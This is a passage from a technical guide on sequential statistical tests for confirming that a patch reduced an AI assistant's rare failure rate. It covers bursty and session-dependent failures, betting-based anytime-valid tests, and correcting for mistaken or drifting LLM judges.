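| Check every tenth request | 5% | 1,940 | 19,400 |

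Counting bursts is as quick as using the full model because the full model uses little besides the start of each burst. Checking every tenth request suits an operator who pays human reviewers and has plenty of traffic. Raising the threshold is slower, but it needs no new scores.

Counting bursts and the two-state scores can both miss a patch that shortens bursts, because both methods assume that a patch only makes bursts rarer. Suppose a patch leaves bursts as frequent as before but cuts each one to a single failure, which halves the failure rate. The total would still drift downward, as if the patch had done nothing. The ordinary scores with a raised threshold would detect this improvement.

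The two-state model also assumes that each outcome depends only on the one before it. *Monitoring Markov Dependent Binary Observations with a Log-Likelihood Ratio Based CUSUM* (2006), a doctoral dissertation, notes that the number of parameters grows exponentially with longer memory. A model in which each outcome depends on the previous ten would need 1,024 failure probabilities, far too many to estimate from a hundred failures. *The Generalized Likelihood Ratio Chart for Monitoring a Proportion with Autocorrelation* (2015) keeps the two-state model but estimates the new rate from the data, so the user doesn't have to choose a target.

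### Counting sessions

If the dependence comes from sessions, the natural remedy is to judge each session as a whole. Suppose sessions average 20 requests, and the 1% failure rate comes from 4% of sessions with five failures each. If the patch is meant to lower the share of sessions with failures to 2%, Wald's test needs about 470 sessions on average, or 9,400 requests. The test that treats requests as independent would stop after 1,940 requests, but the evidence would be far weaker than it appears.

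A formula from survey sampling gives the same answer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses it to explain why repeated answers to one question are not independent observations. The formula gives the design effect as 1 + r(n − 1), where n is the number of requests in each group and r is the correlation between any two of them. In this example r is about 0.2, so the design effect is 4.85, and 4.85 × 1,940 ≈ 9,400. For the on-off fault, with 1,000 requests a day and a correlation of 0.09, the design effect is about 92, so a day's traffic is worth about 11 independent requests.

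*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives an extreme example from AI research, with 5,200 judged responses to only eight distinct prompts. Treating these responses as independent would make the estimated rate look far more certain than it is. The estimate would stay the same, so an operator would have no reason to suspect a problem from looking at it.

The operator can instead keep every request and widen the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly outcomes within a group agree. If the outcomes always agree, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each request counts in full. This retains more information than a pass or fail for each session, but it needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 and reports that, with 11 to 20 groups,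 tests designed for a 5% false-positive rate reach 8% to 12%. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) suggests a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. Each of these methods is for a single planned analysis, not daily checks.

Counting sessions with at least one failure ignores how many failures each contained, so it would miss a patch that cut failures per session from five to one. Long sessions also have more chances to fail, which matters if the patch changes how long sessions last. If the same few users repeatedly return with the same difficult documents, their sessions are not independent either, so the operator should group by user.

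### When the rate wanders or the fault lasts for days

For slower changes, the operator can divide the stream into blocks of time, such as days or weeks, and compare whole blocks. Each block should be longer than a typical burst, and the operator must calculate the test's margin of error from the observed variation between blocks.

Suppose the operator checks 1,000 requests a week and expects 10 failures. If the failure rate stays at exactly 1%, the weekly count has a variance of about 10. If the rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the variance of the count rises to about 35, or 3.5 times as much. At 10,000 requests a week, the variance is 26 times what a constant rate would produce. Checking more requests reduces the sampling noise in the measured rate but not the weekly variation in the underlying rate, so a test that assumes a constant rate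 becomes more misleading as traffic grows.

The Laney p′ chart corrects for this. As *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains, the user first expresses each block's failure rate as a number of ordinary standard errors from the average. The typical difference between neighbouring blocks then determines how much wider the chart's limits should be. Because the method uses only these differences, it can underestimate the variation in a rate that changes slowly over months.

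The correction can change the conclusions. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals whose results varied 4.39 times as much as chance alone would predict. Several hospitals looked unusual before the correction, but only two did afterwards, one worse than expected and one better.

Wider limits also make a drop harder to confirm. With an overdispersion of 4.39, the p-chart needs blocks of about 3,900 requests, instead of 900, before it can detect any drop from 1%.

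Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, offers a sequential method that estimates the total effect of dependence from the differences between neighbouring blocks of observations. The method doesn't assume a particular model of the dependence, but it does assume that the dependence fades quickly. The recommended block length grows with the cube root of the number of observations, so a million requests might be split into blocks of about 100. Almost all blocks that short would fall entirely inside or outside a day-long fault, so the method would greatly underestimate the fault's effect.

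For the fault that is active one day in ten, the operator can score each day as active or clean and run Wald's test on those scores. With a baseline of 10% of days and a target of 5%, the test needs at least 56 clean days and takes about 180 days on average. If the patch was meant to remove the fault entirely, 29 clean days are enough, but a single active day shows that the fault remains.

A hidden-state model treats the fault as a hidden switch. It estimates how often the switch turns on, how long it stays on and how often requests fail in each position. The operator can then tell whether the patch made the fault less frequent or less harmful while active. Xie recommends a similar approach for language models in general, looking for changes in how outcomes depend on what came before and not only in their average. The model's weakness is that it needs data on many active spells. Ninety days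 of logs would contain about eight, enough to estimate how often the fault starts only to within about a third.

Simulation needs fewer assumptions about how failures depend on one another. The operator sets the threshold from simulated records, as in the hospital example, but builds each record from whole days drawn at random from the old logs. This preserves bursts that fall within a single day. If bursts last several days, the operator needs to draw longer stretches of the logs.

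Simulation can also show that a planned trial cannot work. In a five-day trial of the on-off fault, 59% of the simulated records would contain no failures. A record with no failures is the strongest possible evidence that the patch worked, so no threshold could bring the false-signal rate down to 5%.

The quickest way to avoid the wait is to find out what activates the fault. If a particular server causes failures when it is overloaded, the operator can send requests to it during an overload or recreate the overload in a test. The old version failed on 10% of requests under those conditions, so 29 clean requests are as strong evidence against an unchanged fault as 29 clean days of waiting. But the operator needs to confirm the overload from the server's records. If failed requests are the only sign that the fault is active, a clean result could mean either that the patch worked or that the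 fault was dormant.

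## Can the evidence be checked at any moment without misleading?

Operators check results whenever it suits them. They stop when the money for reviewers runs out, resume when more arrives, and check again before a meeting. Wald's test without a lower threshold remains valid under these conditions, because the chance that it ever falsely confirms the patch is at most 5%, however long it runs. Statisticians now explain that limit in terms of gambling, and this explanation has led to tests that need neither a fixed target rate nor independent requests. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys this work.

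### A bet against the old failure rate

Imagine a gambler who doubts that the assistant still fails on at least 1% of requests. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each request, stakes half of the current wealth on a success. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, fair odds pay 1/99 of the stake for each success, and each failure costs the whole stake:

- success: wealth × (1 + 0.5/99) ≈ wealth × 1.00505
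- failure: wealth × 0.5

These multipliers are the likelihood ratios of the 0.5% target against the 1% baseline. The gambler's wealth is therefore how many times more likely the stream is under the target than under the baseline, and its logarithm is Wald's running total.

At a failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At any higher rate, the gambler loses on average. The wealth is therefore an e-process for the claim that the rate is at least 1%, meaning that if the claim is true, the average wealth when the operator stops is at most 1, whatever stopping rule the operator uses.

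If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and quits on reaching 20. The average final wealth can't exceed 1, because none of the bets is favourable. If more than one gambler in twenty reached 20, their winnings alone would bring the average above 1. The same reasoning works for any multiple, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%.

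With no failures, the assistant's wealth reaches 20 after 595 requests. Ville's inequality is nearly exact here because each success raises the wealth by only half a percent, so it can barely overshoot 20. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of ever reaching 20 is about 4.98%, just under the inequality's 5% limit.

A test that signals at 20 is the same as Wald's test without a lower threshold, so it also takes 1,940 requests on average to confirm a patch that met its target. Its advantage is that the operator doesn't have to follow a stopping rule fixed in advance. Ramdas and colleagues point out that Wald set his rule beforehand from the two error rates, whereas a gambler can quit or continue at any time, for any reason.

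In the earlier stream, which had 3 failures in 953 requests, the gambler's wealth falls to 0.75 after the first failure and stands at 15 at the end. If the operator runs out of reviewers at that point, 15 is a fair summary of the evidence so far. If more money arrives two months later, partly because 15 looked promising, the gambler continues from 15 and needs another 58 requests without a failure. A fixed-sample test would not allow this extension, because the operator decided on it after seeing the data.

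The gambler must set each bet before seeing the outcome. An operator can run several gamblers and average their wealth, using weights chosen in advance, but can't report only the richest one.

### When nobody knows the target rate

Staking half the wealth suits a patch that halves the failure rate. A gambler who expects a new rate of q should stake a fraction 1 − q/1% of the wealth, which is 20% if q is 0.8% and 80% if q is 0.2%. If q is right, the logarithm of the wealth grows faster on average with this bet than with any other.

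Maximising the logarithm of wealth, rather than wealth itself, protects the gambler from ruin. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the gambler's average wealth would grow fastest by staking everything on every request. That gambler's wealth reaches 20 after 299 requests without a failure, but the first failure reduces it to zero, and there is a 78% chance of a failure within those 299 requests. A gambler with no wealth left can't recover, however good the later evidence is.

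One way to bet without knowing the rate is to divide the starting wealth among several gamblers. Suppose three gamblers each get one third and expect rates of 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.2%. Their combined wealth reaches 20 by the time one of them has multiplied their share by 60. The table compares this with a single gambler who expects 0.5%.

| Actual new rate | Average requests, all on 0.5% | Average requests, divided three ways |
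|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 820 | at most 850 |
| 0.5% | 1,940 | at most 2,650 |
| 0.7% | 19,900 | at most 9,300 |
| 0.8% | signals only 40% of the time | at most 18,900 |

Dividing the wealth means the test needs up to 37% more data if the guess of 0.5% was right. But it also ensures that the test will eventually confirm a patch that lowered the rate to 0.8%, though only after a very large number of requests.

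The gambler can also learn the rate from the stream. A natural idea is to bet on the failure rate observed so far, but that rate is zero until the first failure, so the gambler would stake everything and go bankrupt. Ramdas and colleagues advise smoothing the estimate. For example, the gambler could expect the next request to fail with probability

(failures so far + 1) / (requests so far + 200).

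The estimated failure rate starts at 0.5% and falls to 0.17% after 400 clean requests, so the gambler stakes more as the clean run gets longer. With no failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 410 requests instead of 595. If the estimate rises above 1%, the gambler must not bet, because a bet on more failures could make money at a true failure rate of 2%, which the claim under test includes.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses bets that work for any loss between 0 and 1, not just pass or fail outcomes. For the assistant, such a bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(0.01 − z), where z is the loss on the request and λ sets the size of the bet. If z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, λ = 0.505 gives the half stake. If z is a severity score, the same bet tests whether average severity is still at least 0.01.

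### An interval that holds at every look

A confidence sequence shows which failure rates the data still allow. To build one, we assign each possible rate a gambler who bets against it using the smoothed estimate. At each moment, the interval contains the rates whose gamblers have less than 20. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% probability that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, however many times the operator looks.

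The table shows the intervals for a patched assistant that fails on exactly 0.5% of requests. The last column gives an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only if the results are checked once, after a number of requests chosen beforehand.

| Requests | Failures | Confidence sequence | Single planned look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.01% to 3.1% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.10% to 1.4% | 0.16% to 1.2% |
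| 3,000 | 15 | 0.21% to 0.99% | 0.28% to 0.82% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.31% to 0.76% | 0.37% to 0.66% |

The confidence sequence doesn't exclude the old rate of 1% until around 3,000 requests. With 15 failures by then, the gambler who bet on 0.5% throughout would have a wealth of about 104, and the one who had to learn the rate would have 24. Making up that difference takes roughly 900 requests at the target rate, so confirming the drop with a confidence sequence takes about 50% more data than Wald's test with the right target.

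In return for that extra data, the operator also learns how large the improvement is. After 10,000 requests, the interval's upper end of 0.76% shows that the patch removed at least about a quarter of the failures, if the old rate was 1%. The operator can compare the same interval with a tolerable failure rate of 0.8% or 0.2% without planning another test.

### A chart made of many gamblers

The bets so far began at the patch. If nobody knows when the rate dropped, a new gambler can start with a wealth of 1 at every request and bet on the requests that follow. The sum of the gamblers' wealth is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and the largest individual wealth is the CUSUM statistic. *E-detectors* generalises both statistics by allowing any e-process in place of the likelihood ratio.

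The guarantee holds because no gambler can expect a profit while the failure rate stays at 1% or more. The average total wealth when the chart stops is therefore at most the amount paid in, which is 1 per request. If the chart stops when the total reaches 9,600, it must have run for at least 9,600 requests on average. The proof requires only that each request before the change had at least a 1% chance of failing, given everything that came before it, so the failure rate can vary and the requests can depend on each other.

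The paper's example is about detecting an improvement. The Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, were losing by several points a game in 2010–11, and the chart was set to detect a rise in their average margin from −1 or below to above 1. The margins varied too much for any standard model, so the method assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. The chart was also set to run for at least 1,000 games on average between false signals, and it signalled during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

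The proof also covers the CUSUM, since the richest gambler never has more than all the gamblers combined. But this is Lorden's bound again, which is very loose for the assistant. To guarantee an average of 9,600 requests between false signals this way, the CUSUM's threshold would have to be 9,600, and confirming the drop would take about 5,400 requests on average. A computed threshold of 18 gives the same ANOS and an average wait of 1,400 requests, but only if the requests are independent and the old rate is exactly 1%. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart keeps the general guarantee with an average wait only slightly above 1,400, so *E-detectors* recommends it when the CUSUM's threshold can't be computed.

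A total of 20 is therefore much weaker evidence on a chart than it is for a single gambler who started at the patch. The gambler's total is an e-process, which limits the probability of a false signal. The chart's total is an e-detector, which limits how often false signals come. A chart that signals at 20 guarantees only that false signals are at least 20 requests apart on average.

Weighting the possible dates, as in the four-stage rollout example, restores the lifetime limit. But if the change could come at any time, later gamblers must start with less and less money, so the delay in detecting the change grows with the logarithm of the time before it and has no upper limit.

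### A valid signal from a dormant fault

Both guarantees require every request to have at least a 1% chance of failing, given everything before it. An unpatched system can easily violate this condition. In the two-state model with an autocorrelation of 0.50, the unpatched assistant fails 0.5% of the time after a success, which is the rate the gambler is betting on. This is why Wald's test confirmed a third of useless patches in that example. Ville's inequality is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the odds aren't fair.

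The fault that is active one day in ten is a more extreme case. At the start of each day, there is a 10% chance that the fault is active and a 1% chance that the first request fails. After 30 clean requests, the chance that the fault is active has fallen to about 0.5%, and the chance that the next request fails has fallen to 0.05%. After a clean day of 1,000 requests, the gambler's wealth has grown about 154-fold. The signal is correct, because the failure rate that day was far below 1%, but the fault can return the next morning.

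In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) study whether one forecaster beats another. They distinguish between a strong hypothesis, which makes a claim about every moment, and a weak one, which makes a claim about the running average. Rejecting the strong hypothesis that a forecaster is never worse than a rival shows only that it was worse at some moment, which is rarely surprising. They therefore built confidence sequences for the average difference so far, which stay valid even if the difference keeps changing. Applying these to 25,165 baseball games, they found that Las Vegas betting odds had outperformed the website FiveThirtyEight on average over most of the ten seasons.

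One of the two hypotheses can be true while the other is false, as in the earlier daily cycle, where the unrepaired assistant fails on 1.5% of requests by day and 0.5% by night. If testing starts in the morning, the average failure rate since the start never drops below 1%. But a gambler who has learned the pattern can bet only at night, and has about a 95% chance of reaching 20 before the second morning. That signal is valid because the strong claim is false, even though the patch did nothing.

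A gambler who always stakes half their wealth can't exploit the pattern this way. Their expected wealth is a product of multipliers, and a product of numbers with a given average is largest when the numbers are equal, so uneven failure rates never help this gambler more than a steady rate with the same average. So, with 95% probability, the average failure rate since the patch is below 1% whenever the wealth is at 20 or more. This guarantee doesn't extend to gamblers who adjust their stakes, so an operator who adapts the bets needs to know which claim the test rejects.

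Limiting the claim to the running average doesn't solve the problem of the dormant fault. If the fault is dormant on the first day after the patch, the true average failure rate since the patch is zero. A valid confidence sequence would indicate a low rate that day and rise when the fault returned.

The operator wants to apply the test's result to the future, which requires an assumption about how the system behaves. Timans and colleagues monitor models for a rise in risk and also describe a reversed test that confirms the risk is low. Its assurance holds indefinitely if the data always come from the same distribution, but they state that it doesn't apply when the distribution can shift.

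The best remedy is to set the odds by what an unrepaired system would do next. If active spells average 3 days and dormant spells 27, the chance that the fault returns after a clean day is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. With one fair bet a day at those odds, even a gambler who staked everything each time would need 80 clean days to reach 20. We got the same number earlier when we calculated how long an unrepaired fault can stay dormant. Betting lets us check the evidence often without being misled, but it doesn't shorten the wait when a fault seldom appears.

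### Betting on deployed models

Most recent work uses these bets to detect deterioration. In one experiment, Timans and colleagues gave an image classifier pictures of a kind it had not been trained on, raising their share by five percentage points every 200 steps. An alarm based on the average error so far reacted quickly but gave too many false alarms. The betting methods kept false alarms within the 10% limit but took longer to react. The paper's analysis also shows that a later change takes longer to detect, as with a Wald total that never restarts.

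An AI service also changes while someone is testing it. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, study a system that retrieves documents and returns a set of possible answers. A miss is a set without the correct answer. Their method, Anytime-FC-RAG, is meant to keep its guarantee while the operator replaces the language model, the documents or the settings as often as desired:

1. Choose the new configuration, and only then collect fresh labelled questions to test it.
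2. Use those questions to calculate an allowance, which is an upper bound on the new configuration's miss rate.
3. Fix the allowance and the bet before each question arrives.
4. Keep one gambler betting that misses exceed the allowance, and never reset the wealth.

If the operator calculates 100 allowances, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is wrong. Anytime-FC-RAG therefore divides a single error budget among all the allowances, including any that the operator calculates and then discards. The chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most this budget plus the gambler's error limit. This limit holds even if the updates are not independent.

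Dubey and Huo tested the method on multiple-choice questions, using stored scores from a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They simulated streams of questions, some of which switched to a single subject after 500 questions. With a total error budget of 5%, the method raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 streams where a separate audit had found the switch harmful. It raised no alarm in the 222 streams with a harmless switch or no switch. In another test, they replaced the model with a smaller one and set a target miss rate of 10%. The actual rate was 8.9% when they calibrated the new model on fresh questions and 15.4% when they reused the old model's scores.

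The researchers also compared the gambler with CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts tuned to the true new miss rate. When misses rose from 10% to 12.3%, the charts detected the change within 5,000 questions over 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the gambler. But the charts' thresholds were set for 5,000 questions. Over 20,000 questions with no change in the miss rate, the charts gave false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs, compared with 3.6% for the gambler. An operator who knows the new miss rate and the length of the trial in advance can therefore do better with a classical chart.

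Confirming a patch reverses the direction of the bet, and the error budget then turns the earlier precaution of using a low estimate of the baseline into a full guarantee. Suppose the old version failed 100 times in 10,000 requests. The operator can assign half of a 5% error budget to a lower bound for the old rate, which comes to 0.81%, and the other half to the bet, which must then reach 40. Confirming a drop to 0.5% takes about 5,300 requests on average, compared with 1,940 when the old rate is known to be 1%.

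If developers ship five patches and test each one with a new gambler, limiting the chance of a false confirmation to 1% per patch keeps the total chance to at most 5%. Each gambler must then reach a wealth of 100, which takes about 2,980 requests on average at the target rate. A single gambler who bet through all five patches would need to reach just 20, but that would show only that at least one version had a lower failure rate. That gambler would also have lost some wealth on the ineffective patches before the effective one arrived.

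All these tests need someone to define the failure in advance. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) instead let the gambler work out what has changed. Before each new text or image, the gambler bets on which feature has become more common. The gambler wins the bet if the new item shows that feature more strongly than a set of items from before the change. In one version, a language model proposes the features as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

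A test of this method at the University of California, San Francisco used clinical notes that an AI system drafted and doctors then edited. The notes came from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known model update in the rheumatology department. Monitors that learned what to bet on detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The proposed questions also suggested what had improved. Doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary text, and many of the rheumatologists had reported the same improvements.

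This is close to what an operator wants to learn about a patch, but the method signals any change, good or bad. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits only how often false signals occur and becomes exact only as the comparison set grows. In the experiments, 30 items were enough to control false signals. But if a failure occurs in 1% of requests, a set of 30 would contain no failures 74% of the time, and the old rate would appear to be zero. The method is therefore better suited to finding out what a patch changed than to confirming that a rare failure became rarer.

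Ville's inequality also fails if the likelihood ratios are estimates. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from an automatic checker to stop AI agents that are heading for a wrong answer. It learns from examples how much more likely a sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones, so a threshold of 20 no longer guarantees that at most 5% of successful runs will be stopped. It instead sets the threshold from the highest value that the evidence reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. That set must contain at least 59 runs to give 95% confidence in the 5% limit. On one dataset, stopping the unpromising runs preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the text generated.

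An operator who bets on a judge's scores instead of counted failures could use the same remedy, with old logs in place of successful runs. Each calibration record would have to be as long as the planned trial, so for a trial of 5,000 requests, 59 records would require 295,000 requests from before the patch. With pass-or-fail outcomes and a well-measured baseline, the operator can calculate the odds directly, without these records. But the odds are fair only if the judge applies the same standard throughout, because a judge who becomes more lenient increases the operator's winnings just as a successful patch would.

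## What if the failures are miscounted?

So far, we have assumed that someone correctly identifies every failure. In practice, a test counts the responses that a judge flags as failures, and the judge may be a person, a classifier or a language model. Because judges make mistakes, the share of responses they flag can stay high after a good patch or fall after a useless one.

### From failures to verdicts

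Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. Together they determine the observed rate, which is the share of all responses that the judge flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Suppose the assistant's judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. Before the patch, when 1% of responses fail, the judge flags 1.89% of them all. If the patch lowers the failure rate to 0.2%, the judge flags 1.18%. The true rate has fallen by 80%, but the observed rate has fallen by only 38%. Even a perfect fix would leave the observed rate at 1%.

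False positives matter this much because good responses far outnumber failures. Just over half of the flags before the patch are mistakes, and that share rises to 85% after the failure rate drops to 0.2%.

An operator who ignores these mistakes may be unable to confirm any improvement. Suppose human reviewers measured the old failure rate as 1%, and the operator runs Wald's test for a drop from 1% to 0.5% on the judge's verdicts. Even if the patch eliminated the failure, the judge would still wrongly flag 1% of responses, so the test would have at most a 5% chance of confirming a drop.

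The remedy is to convert both failure rates with the formula and test for a drop in the observed rate from 1.89% to 1.45%. These rates are closer together, so the test needs more data. The table gives the average amount of data that Wald's test without a lower threshold needs when the patch meets its target of 0.5%.

| Judge | Observed rate before and after | Average requests to confirm |
|---|---|---|
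| No mistakes | 1.00%, 0.50% | 1,940 |
| Misses 10% of failures | 0.90%, 0.45% | 2,150 |
| Wrongly flags 1% of good responses | 1.99%, 1.50% | 4,360 |
| Both | 1.89%, 1.45% | 5,160 |

Missed failures have little effect here, but false positives more than double the wait. The operator can remove most of the false positives by having a person read each flagged response. The test then takes about 2,150 requests again, and the reviewer reads only about 31 responses.

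### Correcting the rate from a human-checked sample

To estimate the failure rate itself, we can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. They estimate the judge's two error rates from a calibration sample of responses that people and the judge have both labelled.

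The correction has an advantage when the failure rate is changing. If the judge still behaves the same way, its sensitivity and false-positive rate carry over to the patched version, but the share of its flags that are real doesn't. That share is 48% before the patch and 31% after the failure rate drops to 0.5%. An operator who kept using 48% would estimate that the judge caught real failures in 0.69% of requests, when the true figure is 0.45%.

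The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the calibration sample is finite. To calculate its variance, Lee and colleagues add the variances from the judged requests and from each of the two estimated error rates, then divide the total by (sensitivity − false-positive rate)². Suppose the judge flagged 10 of 1,000 good responses and 90 of 100 failures in the calibration sample, then flagged 1.45% of 10,000 responses from the patched assistant. The corrected failure rate is 0.5%, but its 95% margin of error is about 0.74 percentage points, so the old rate of 1% is still plausible. Judging a million more requests would only reduce the margin to about 0.69 points, because nearly all of it comes from estimating the false-positive rate on just 1,000 good responses.

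A bootstrap can carry uncertainty about a grader's accuracy into the corrected failure rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two criticisms of a scientific paper were similar. The model had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 rounds redraws both results along with the papers, then recalculates the corrected rate. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, which is far too wide a range to measure a failure that occurs in 1% of requests.

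When failures are rare, it can be better for reviewers to read the assistant's responses directly than to calibrate the judge. If they read 1,100 random responses from the patched assistant, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate below about 0.35% to beat human review when the failure rate is 0.5%. The same researchers tested seven language-model judges on human preferences between chatbots, where the rates are far less extreme, and none beat human review with the same number of labels.

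Confirming a drop doesn't require the exact rates. The operator can run the judge on logged responses from the old version and use the observed rate as the baseline. If the judge makes mistakes equally often on both versions, the observed rate falls only if the failure rate falls.

### When the judge treats the two versions differently

That condition may not hold, because a patch often changes how answers look as well as whether they are right. Each of the following changes gives almost the same observed rate.

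| What changed | True failure rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1.89% |
| The patch halved the failure rate | 0.5% | 1.45% |
| The judge's false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.55% | 1% | 1.44% |
| The judge's sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% | 1% | 1.44% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared estimate of the judge's errors widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

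The judge was much worse at separating Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measured this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, and found 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A method calibrated separately for each model got the direction right but put the gap at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends checking J on each model's outputs before trusting a comparison. Similar J values don't guarantee a sound result, though. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their J values were not clearly different, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference.

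With random human audits, the operator doesn't have to assume that the judge's errors stay the same. Reviewers label randomly chosen responses, and the operator uses the judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. In simulations, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reversed how all the judges responded to the main quality signal in about 8% of cases. The method's guarantee still held, though a bad judge made the method less efficient.

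The random choice need not give every response the same chance of being labelled by a person. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) compares two versions of a model on the same prompts to decide whether accuracy improved, worsened or changed negligibly. A common approach uses most labels on prompts where the judge is unsure. But if a person labels one of the rarely chosen prompts and finds the judge was wrong, that label must be weighted heavily to represent all the prompts nobody checked. Because a single label could then cause a large loss, the test must keep every bet small, so evidence builds slowly.

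Their method, SOLD, therefore chooses each prompt for labeling with a probability at least proportional to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. In simulations and on two datasets, it needed fewer total labels than the alternatives. The common approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy improved from 93.3% to 99.9%. This finding matters for rare failures because most missed ones are in responses that the judge passed, perhaps with confidence.

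### When the judge itself changes

A judge may also change at about the time of the patch. The operator may upgrade it in the same release, or its provider may replace the model without changing its name. Human judging can change too, for example when new reviewers join.

A newer judge may be more lenient than the version it replaces, which would make a false confirmation more likely. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma seemed stricter, but the difference was small and uncertain on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific justification for each.

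If the new judge shifts every score by a similar amount, recalibration is enough. If it ranks responses in a different order, the operator has to score the old ones again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, it shouldn't be used at all. Zhang and Yang propose a check to tell these cases apart before a new judge takes over, using about 200 judge calls on examples of known quality. The examples should resemble real traffic, because Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on their specially chosen examples and only 0.11 on the wider set.

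The most direct check after a patch is blind rescoring. The operator takes stored responses from before and after the patch, removes anything that identifies the version, shuffles them, and has one fixed judge score them all in the same session. A change in the judge between the two periods then can't affect the comparison. If humans do the scoring, hiding the version also prevents their hopes for the patch from biasing their verdicts.

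Blind rescoring needs a lot of responses when the judge is imperfect. Kaur's fixed-sample calculation required 3,679 requests per version, but with our judge's error rates it requires about 10,200. Blind rescoring also doesn't help if the judge misreads the patched version's style, because the judge would still misread it when scoring both versions in the same session.

Rescoring a smaller, fixed set of items can show whether a judge changes during a trial. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end, because providers can change which model a name refers to. One judge failed all 12 checks when its provider withdrew access. Detecting a subtle change in scoring takes many more items.

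### Separating a changed judge from a changed system

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns fixed items into a sequential test that runs alongside the main one. Li's system watches for falling quality, and its purpose is to determine whether the product got worse or the judge changed:

1. A cheap judge scores every response, and a stronger judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap one.
2. The strong judge also keeps rescoring anchors, which are old responses with fixed human labels.
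3. One e-process collects evidence that quality has fallen. Another collects evidence that the gap between the strong judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors has changed.
4. If only the first raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system changed. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or soon enough afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed.

This works because changing the product can't alter the anchors or their labels, so if the scores on them shift, the judge must have changed. The permitted delay in the last step (the guard window) matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main stream, and the main alarm may come first.

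Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, all with human ratings. Li ran 60 simulated streams for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. The main configuration used 200 anchors and rescored one of them after every five items.

In one test, Li replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The method detected the change in all 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 50 of the 60 TL;DR streams. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. It never attributed the change to the system, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main test checked only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them.

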